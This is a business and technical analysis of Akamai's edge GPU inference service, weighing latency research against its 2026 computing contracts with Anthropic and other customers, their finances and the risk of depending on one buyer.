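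Sharing works because language models are slow. Xia and colleagues note that a web server often handles a request in tens of milliseconds, while the delay between distant regions can reach 200 milliseconds, so companies handle web traffic in the nearest region. A language model often takes seconds or tens of seconds, so the trip to another continent is a small part of the total. This weakens the comparison with Akamai's original business, where distance could easily be the largest part of the wait.

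Their results don't favor putting all the GPUs in one building, though. Their system keeps GPUs in several regions and sends requests to another region only when the local GPUs are full. It reduced the total cost of serving by 25 percent compared with keeping each region separate. Akamai's orchestrator could do something similar across the 20 or so cities where Akamai has GPUs.

A customer whose job uses many GPUs at once needs them in one place. *DeServe* reports that splitting one model between machines across the United States cut its output by 58 percent compared with keeping the machines together, because GPUs sat idle while data crossed the country. Post-training on hundreds of GPUs would also be slower if they were in different cities.

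### Is the nearest server the fastest?

Often it isn't, because a nearby server may have a queue. Toniolo, Thorstenson and Dinesh (2026), in *GORGO*, divide the wait for the first token into three parts:

wait for first token = network delay + time in the queue + time to read the prompt

The last part can be long because the model has to process all of the input before it writes anything, and the conversations in their data averaged about 18,000 tokens of input. A server that handled the earlier part of the same conversation may still have the results in memory, which lets it skip most of the work. A distant server with those results can therefore answer sooner than a nearby one without them.

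Toniolo and colleagues tested this with GPUs in Virginia, Frankfurt and Seoul. All requests started in Virginia. Their method weighed all three parts when choosing a server. Compared with a simpler rule that kept each conversation on the same server, it shortened the slowest waits for a first token (the 95th percentile) by 6.9 to 15.5 percent and the slowest complete answers by 14.3 to 30.9 percent.

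In one run, the software learned to ignore the queues and sent every request to the nearest site. The slowest first tokens then arrived 17 percent sooner than under the next-best method, but complete answers took a long time. The server let new requests join the batch it was already processing, so each user got a first token quickly but then shared the GPU with everyone else. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, also warns that a fast first token doesn't guarantee a fast answer. Akamai could therefore advertise a fast first token from a nearby site that was too small for its traffic.

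*A Measurement Study of LLM Inference Trade-offs Across Edge Continuum Hardware* (2026) is somewhat more favorable to nearby computing. It compared models on local devices and nearby servers and found that no choice was best for accuracy, speed, model size and energy together. Some servers that generated text faster became less attractive once the researchers counted the time to deliver each token. But they added that delay artificially rather than measuring it on working networks, so users of a real service may see different results.

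Akamai's own figures are more favorable. In its March announcement of the GPU purchase, Akamai said its service reduces delay by up to 2.5 times and saves up to 86 percent on inference compared with traditional hyperscaler infrastructure. These are best-case figures, and they don't show how much a customer gains from having the same GPU closer, because the services compared can also differ in hardware and price.

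### An analyst's doubts

On the February call, Scotiabank analyst Patrick Colville asked why GPUs at the edge should become a big market when ordinary processors there had not. He said edge computing had been a good business, but most work had stayed on people's own devices or in the hyperscalers' central data centers.

Leighton replied with the arguments about video and speech, and added that GPUs had become much faster. When a model took two seconds to respond, nobody would notice another 20 milliseconds of delay from distance. If it responds in 40 milliseconds, that delay is a third of the total wait. Akamai's test supports the premise that models respond this fast for a single short request, but heavy loads and long prompts lengthen the wait. Many newer models also reason at length before they answer, which makes distance matter less.

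Colville's comparison has a weakness that Leighton didn't mention. A phone can do many of the jobs that edge processors do, but it can't hold a large AI model. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model need 35 GB even at 4 bits per weight, more than the memory of most phones and laptops. Work that would once have stayed on the device may therefore move to a server, and some of it could go to a nearby one.

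But the devices are improving too. *Edge-First Language Model Inference* (2025) uses "edge" to mean the user's own device, which runs small models and sends harder questions to the cloud. That leaves less for servers in nearby cities to do. Akamai lists self-driving cars among the systems that need its service to make decisions in milliseconds, but a car has to brake even when it has no signal, so its maker will surely keep such decisions on board. A nearby data center could still help with slower tasks, such as planning a route through roadworks.

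Customers' stated reasons for using Akamai are mixed. A week after the launch, Akamai (2025) reported a surge in demand for uses such as live video analysis and chatbots. Better evidence that customers value proximity is that the hyperscalers use Akamai's computing to get closer to their users, even though they have their own data centers. But when Leighton described six recent cloud customers in August, he explicitly mentioned low delay for only one, a Polish company that runs simulations. For the others he mentioned cost, predictable bills, performance or throughput.

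The early sell-out in 20 cities may reflect the scarcity of GPUs as well as demand for nearby computing. Some of those customers might have been just as happy with the same GPUs at a central site.

### What the $200 million contract adds

The contract is good evidence that a large technology company will rent a dedicated cluster from Akamai, but weak evidence that customers will pay to run AI near their users. A company that mainly wanted short delays for users all over the country would more likely have asked for several hundred GPUs in each of several cities, which Akamai was ready to sell. In May, McGowan described demand both for a few thousand GPUs in particular locations and for equipment spread over 20 to 30 locations.

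The location could still have mattered to this customer, which may need the cluster close to its own offices or data centers, or to users in one large city. Akamai's phrase "at the metro edge" is consistent with any of these. The contract's other cloud services may well run near users, but they make up only a small part of the contract's value, and the customer may have chosen some of them for reasons other than distance.

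A price comparison would be stronger evidence than the size of the contract. If supply were no longer short and customers still paid noticeably more per GPU-hour for small groups of GPUs in 20 cities than for the same number in one building, Akamai could show that they valued the locations themselves.

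## What contracts followed, and how does this one compare?

In the seven months after it disclosed the $200 million contract, Akamai announced three larger ones worth about $14 billion in total. Anthropic signed the largest and, according to Bloomberg, the second largest. The February contract is small compared with these and even smaller compared with Anthropic's deals with other suppliers, but it probably carries less risk for Akamai.

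### The $1.8 billion contract

On May 7, 2026, Akamai said in its first-quarter results that a "leading frontier model provider" in the United States had committed $1.8 billion over seven years for CIS. Leighton called it the largest customer deal in Akamai's history, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic signs $1.8bn cloud contract with Akamai* (2026). He also said it followed the $200 million contract, though that doesn't mean one led to the other.

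Bloomberg named Anthropic as the customer the next day. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Inks $1.8 Billion Computing Deal With Akamai* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter, who said Anthropic needed the capacity to meet surging demand for its software. Anthropic declined to comment, and Akamai would not add to its announcement.

Akamai's shares rose more than 26 percent in late trading on the day of the announcement. The Next Web reported that Akamai expected $20 million to $25 million in revenue from the contract in the fourth quarter of 2026, about a third of the contract's quarterly average over seven years.

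### The $600 million contract

On August 6, Akamai announced that a US technology company would spend more than $600 million over four years on CIS for robotics development. Akamai didn't specify in the release whether the customer is renting GPUs, ordinary processors or both. Of the three later contracts, this one is most like February's, with the same term but three times the yearly value.

Akamai said that by then it had signed more than $2.8 billion of multi-year CIS contracts in 2026. The February, May and August contracts add up to about $2.6 billion, so smaller customers probably account for the remaining $200 million or so.

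### The $11.6 billion contract

The contract that Anthropic signed on September 24 is for CPU capacity. A CPU (central processing unit) is the general-purpose processor that runs a computer's operating system, databases and most ordinary programs. AI companies need CPUs as well as GPUs. If a user asks a model to fix a fault in an app, GPUs run the model while it writes the new code, and CPUs then run the code and its tests, perhaps dozens of times. This kind of work may explain the size of the order, but Akamai referred only to Anthropic's "accelerating CPU workload demands", as quoted by Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic teams up with Akamai in $11.6bn cloud partnership*.

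Anthropic can add up to $9 billion, which would bring the total to about $20 billion. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Akamai's 11.6 billion dollar Anthropic deal ties cloud revenue* that Akamai expects to start service in late 2027, expand it through 2028 and eventually earn about $1.7 billion a year from it. Nordqvist also notes that the commitment depends on Akamai meeting delivery and availability conditions.

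Akamai estimates that the contract will require $5.5 billion of capital expenditure, more than twice the $2.6 billion book value of all the property and equipment it owned at the end of June. On the November call, McGowan said Akamai had contracted for all the data center space and power and had secured about 70 percent of the hardware and components. Lincoln reports that the price Anthropic pays can also adjust if the parts Akamai has not yet ordered become more expensive.

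### The warrant

Akamai also gave Anthropic a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price for a set period. If the share price rises above the fixed price in that period, the holder can buy shares for less than they are worth. Otherwise, the holder can let the warrant expire.

This warrant lasts seven years and covers nonvoting preferred shares, which Anthropic could convert into 7,741,020 common shares, or about 5 percent of Akamai. Novaknown's *Anthropic Can Build 5% Akamai Stake Through Cloud Spending* (2026) gives the price as $111.33 per common share, so buying them all would cost about $862 million.

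Anthropic earns the right in stages. About 2 percent of Akamai's stock goes with the $11.6 billion commitment, and each further $3 billion that Anthropic commits brings roughly another 1 percent. At any moment, the gain from using the warrant would be:

gain = number of shares × (share price − $111.33)

If Akamai's shares traded at $150, the first 2 percent (about 3.1 million shares) would be worth $120 million to Anthropic, or 1 percent of what it has agreed to spend. At $200 a share, the gain would be $275 million, or 2.4 percent. The warrant works like a small discount that grows as Akamai's share price rises. Existing shareholders bear the cost, because each would own a smaller part of the company.

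### Does the $11.6 billion include the earlier $1.8 billion?

Akamai's $11.6 billion contract with Anthropic almost certainly doesn't include the $2.8 billion that Akamai had already announced. A Reuters report in KSL's *Akamai signs $11.6 billion cloud deal with Anthropic* describes the new contract as adding to the earlier sum, and Riley also describes it as "on top of" that sum.

Akamai's November figures suggest that the September contract did not absorb the $1.8 billion one. The company put its multi-year commitments for 2026 at more than $14 billion, which is consistent with $11.6 billion plus $2.8 billion, or $14.4 billion. If the September contract had absorbed the $1.8 billion one, the total would be about $12.6 billion.

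The $2.8 billion came from several customers, including the unnamed companies that signed in February and August, though readers of Kelly's article could think it all came from Anthropic.

### The four contracts compared

| Announced in 2026 | Total | Term | Average per year | Hardware | Capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 19 | About $200 million | 4 years | $50 million | Several thousand RTX PRO 6000 GPUs | No separate figure; about $60 million in the earlier example |
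| May 7 | $1.8 billion | 7 years | $257 million | Not specified in the release | About $800 million, implied by Akamai's May figures |
| August 6 | More than $600 million | 4 years | $150 million | Not specified in the release | Not specified in the release |
| September 24 | $11.6 billion | 7 years | $1.66 billion | CPUs | About $5.5 billion |

The February contract is 1.4 percent of the $14.4 billion. If its cluster cost $60 million, Akamai can also recover its money faster than on the two seven-year contracts, because the February contract brings in 83 cents a year for each dollar of equipment. At full revenue, the September contract will bring in about 31 cents, almost the same as the 32 cents for May's.

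Akamai expects running costs to take a quarter of revenue for the 2026 contracts as a group. If the same share applies to the September contract, Akamai will keep about $1.3 billion a year and need 4.3 years at full revenue to recover $5.5 billion. The February contract would take 1.6 years in the earlier example.

The gap matters most if a customer stops paying. After two years at full revenue, Akamai would have recovered less than half of what it spent on equipment for the September contract, while the February cluster in the example would already have paid for itself.

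### Akamai's forecasts and results

The new contracts did little for Akamai's revenue in 2026. Its forecasts for the year narrowed, and the top of the range fell.

| Date of forecast | Revenue in 2026 | Adjusted earnings per share |
|---|---|---|
| February | Up 5 to 8%, or about $4.42 billion to $4.54 billion | $6.20 to $7.20 |
| May | $4.445 billion to $4.550 billion | $6.40 to $7.15 |
| August | $4.445 billion to $4.530 billion | $6.40 to $7.05 |
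| November | $4.440 billion to $4.465 billion | $6.47 to $6.68 |

CIS revenue rose from $94 million in the last quarter of 2025 to $95 million, $99 million and $109 million in the next three. Year-over-year growth slowed from 45 percent to 34 percent. CIS would need about $168 million in the fourth quarter, $59 million more than in the third, to reach the 50 percent growth for the year that Akamai forecast in May. But in November Akamai forecast that its total revenue would rise by only $23–48 million from the third quarter to the fourth. So CIS will probably miss the May forecast, partly because of the delays that pushed about $30 million into 2027.

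The forecast for capital expenditure changed far more. In February, Akamai planned to spend roughly $1.0 billion to $1.2 billion in 2026. By November, the forecast was about $3.5 billion to $3.7 billion, or around 80 percent of revenue. Most of the increase falls in the fourth quarter, when Akamai is buying about $1.7 billion of memory and other components in advance for the September contract. KSL reports that Akamai authorized the electronics company Jabil to buy about that much memory under an existing agreement. Without those purchases, Akamai expected to spend $745 million to $945 million in the quarter, about as much as in all of 2025.

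Akamai's third-quarter net profit was $117.1 million, or $0.77 per share, down from a year earlier, according to *Akamai Technologies Inc Profit Drops In Q3* (2026). Its adjusted profit was $262 million.

The company also took on more debt. In May, its lenders agreed to raise the limit on its debt relative to earnings for two quarters, according to Akamai's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). That month it issued $3.5 billion of convertible notes, up from a planned $2.6 billion, which brought its total from $4.1 billion at the end of December to $7.6 billion at the end of June.

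Akamai expects to start earning a return on this spending in 2027. In November it forecast CIS revenue of $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion for that year, with 70 to 75 percent of it in the second half. It expects total company revenue to exceed $7 billion in 2028. A full year of the February contract would have provided 11 percent of CIS revenue under Akamai's original forecast for 2026, but the contract would provide about 4 percent in 2027.

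Lincoln reports that Akamai plans to use mainly its existing cash and cash from operations to fund the expansion through 2028 and deal with the notes due in 2027, though it may borrow more. McGowan expects non-cash changes in lease costs to reduce Akamai's margin by one or two percentage points in 2027.

### Other companies' contracts

Anthropic's deals with other suppliers show how large AI computing contracts had become by 2026. The table compares them with the February contract, using the earlier estimates of 3,000 GPUs and 3.5 megawatts for Akamai's cluster.

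| Supplier | Size | Value | Relative to the February contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akamai, February contract | About 3,000 GPUs; 3.5 megawatts | $50 million a year | 1 |
| SpaceX, Colossus 1 | More than 220,000 GPUs; more than 300 megawatts | — | 73 times the GPUs |
| TeraWulf, Kentucky | About 401 megawatts | About $950 million a year for 20 years | 19 times the yearly value |
| Nscale, West Virginia | — | $45 billion in total | 225 times the total value |
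| Amazon | Up to 5,000 megawatts | — | Up to 1,400 times the power |

ICTbusiness' *Anthropic Signs $1.8 Billion Computing Deal with Akamai* gives the power figures for Colossus 1 and Amazon. The Amazon figure is a ceiling, so Anthropic may use much less. Riley gives the terms of the TeraWulf lease, and KSL gives the terms of the contract with Nscale, a neocloud.

Colossus 1 is the clearest comparison because both clusters can be measured in GPUs. It has 55 times as many as Akamai's cluster if Akamai's has 4,000, and 110 times as many if Akamai's has 2,000. Even with 9,000 GPUs, Akamai's cluster would be less than a twentieth the size of Colossus 1.

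Comparing the contracts' yearly values can mislead. Per megawatt, TeraWulf will receive about $2.4 million a year, while Akamai will receive around $14 million from the February contract. This is most likely because Anthropic is leasing space and power from TeraWulf and will supply the computers itself, whereas Akamai's customer also gets the GPUs, the network and the staff who run them. TeraWulf's price comes to about $197 a month per kilowatt, very close to the $200 assumed for colocation in the estimate of Akamai's costs, although Akamai would probably pay a higher rate for a much smaller space.

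Anthropic is also an unusually large buyer, and the February contract looks much larger when compared with ordinary cloud purchases. The hardware maker that signed with Akamai for $47 million over five years will spend $9.4 million a year, less than a fifth of the February contract's annual value.

### Is the demand likely to last?

Akamai's best evidence of demand is its customers' multi-year spending commitments. A seven-year commitment is stronger evidence than Akamai's GPUs selling out by August, which could reflect a few busy months.

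Anthropic's second order was more than six times as large as the first and came less than five months later. This suggests that Anthropic had sharply raised its forecast of its needs. The order is weaker evidence that Anthropic was pleased with Akamai's service, because Akamai did not expect to earn any revenue from the May contract until the fourth quarter.

Emarketer analyst Jacob Bourne told Reuters that companies will keep building infrastructure for AI agents, which need more and more computing, despite growing worries about the harm such agents could do. He also said the potential stake in Akamai could be seen as "a vote of confidence" in lasting demand. The warrant is weak evidence of that, since Anthropic doesn't have to buy any shares and would do so only if the price was favorable. The $11.6 billion commitment is much better evidence of lasting demand.

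A shortage can also exaggerate demand. A company that expects to need 3,000 GPUs may reserve 4,000 if it fears none will be available later. Committed contracts limit this, because the customer has to pay for the extra 1,000, but they don't prevent it. If supply improves, some customers may find they have reserved too much and order less next time.

Reliance on one customer is a more serious concern. If Bloomberg was right about the May contract, Anthropic accounts for $13.4 billion of the $14.4 billion, or 93 percent. Akamai expects the contracts it signed in 2026 to bring in about $2.2 billion a year once they are all fully running. Nearly $2 billion of that would come from Anthropic, more than a quarter of the $7 billion in total revenue that Akamai expects in 2028.

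Those contracts are therefore poor evidence of broad demand. They mostly show that one fast-growing company, Anthropic, expects to need a great deal of computing. Its contracts with Nscale, TeraWulf and Akamai alone come to about $77 billion over many years. In May it was seeking $50 billion from investors, according to ICTbusiness, so its ability to pay may depend on their confidence as well as on its sales.

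**Share ownership between suppliers and customers** makes orders harder to interpret. Akamai gave Anthropic a right to its stock in return for orders, while Micron invested in Anthropic and also agreed to supply it with memory. In either case, the supplier provides part of the customer's reason to buy or part of its money to pay. If many deals worked this way, the industry's orders could grow faster than the actual use of AI.

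This objection is fairly weak in Akamai's case. A benefit worth 1 or 2 percent of the price could tip Anthropic's choice between two similar suppliers, but it could hardly persuade the company to buy $11.6 billion of computing it didn't need.

**Spending ahead of revenue** is the third risk. Akamai is buying $1.7 billion of components about a year before the service that will use them begins. Buying early protects it from further price increases and shortages. But if memory becomes cheaper in 2027, Akamai will have paid too much, and if the data centers are late, the components will earn nothing until they open. Nordqvist sees the contract as part of a wider pattern in which suppliers take on more of the financing and demand risk of AI. He argues that Akamai now has to turn the components into working capacity without letting the cost overwhelm its returns.

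Akamai says it has planned cautiously. McGowan said in November that the forecast for 2028 includes nothing from Anthropic's $9 billion option, and that Akamai has also left other multibillion-dollar deals out of its plans. It intends to have room for more contracts worth several hundred million dollars each. Signing these with other companies would make Akamai less dependent on Anthropic.

All three concerns apply less to the February contract. The customer is probably not Anthropic, Akamai has not disclosed any warrant for it, and the equipment would probably pay for itself in less than half the term. The contract is better evidence than the September one that demand for Akamai's GPUs extends beyond one company, though at $50 million a year it can't offset much of Akamai's reliance on Anthropic.
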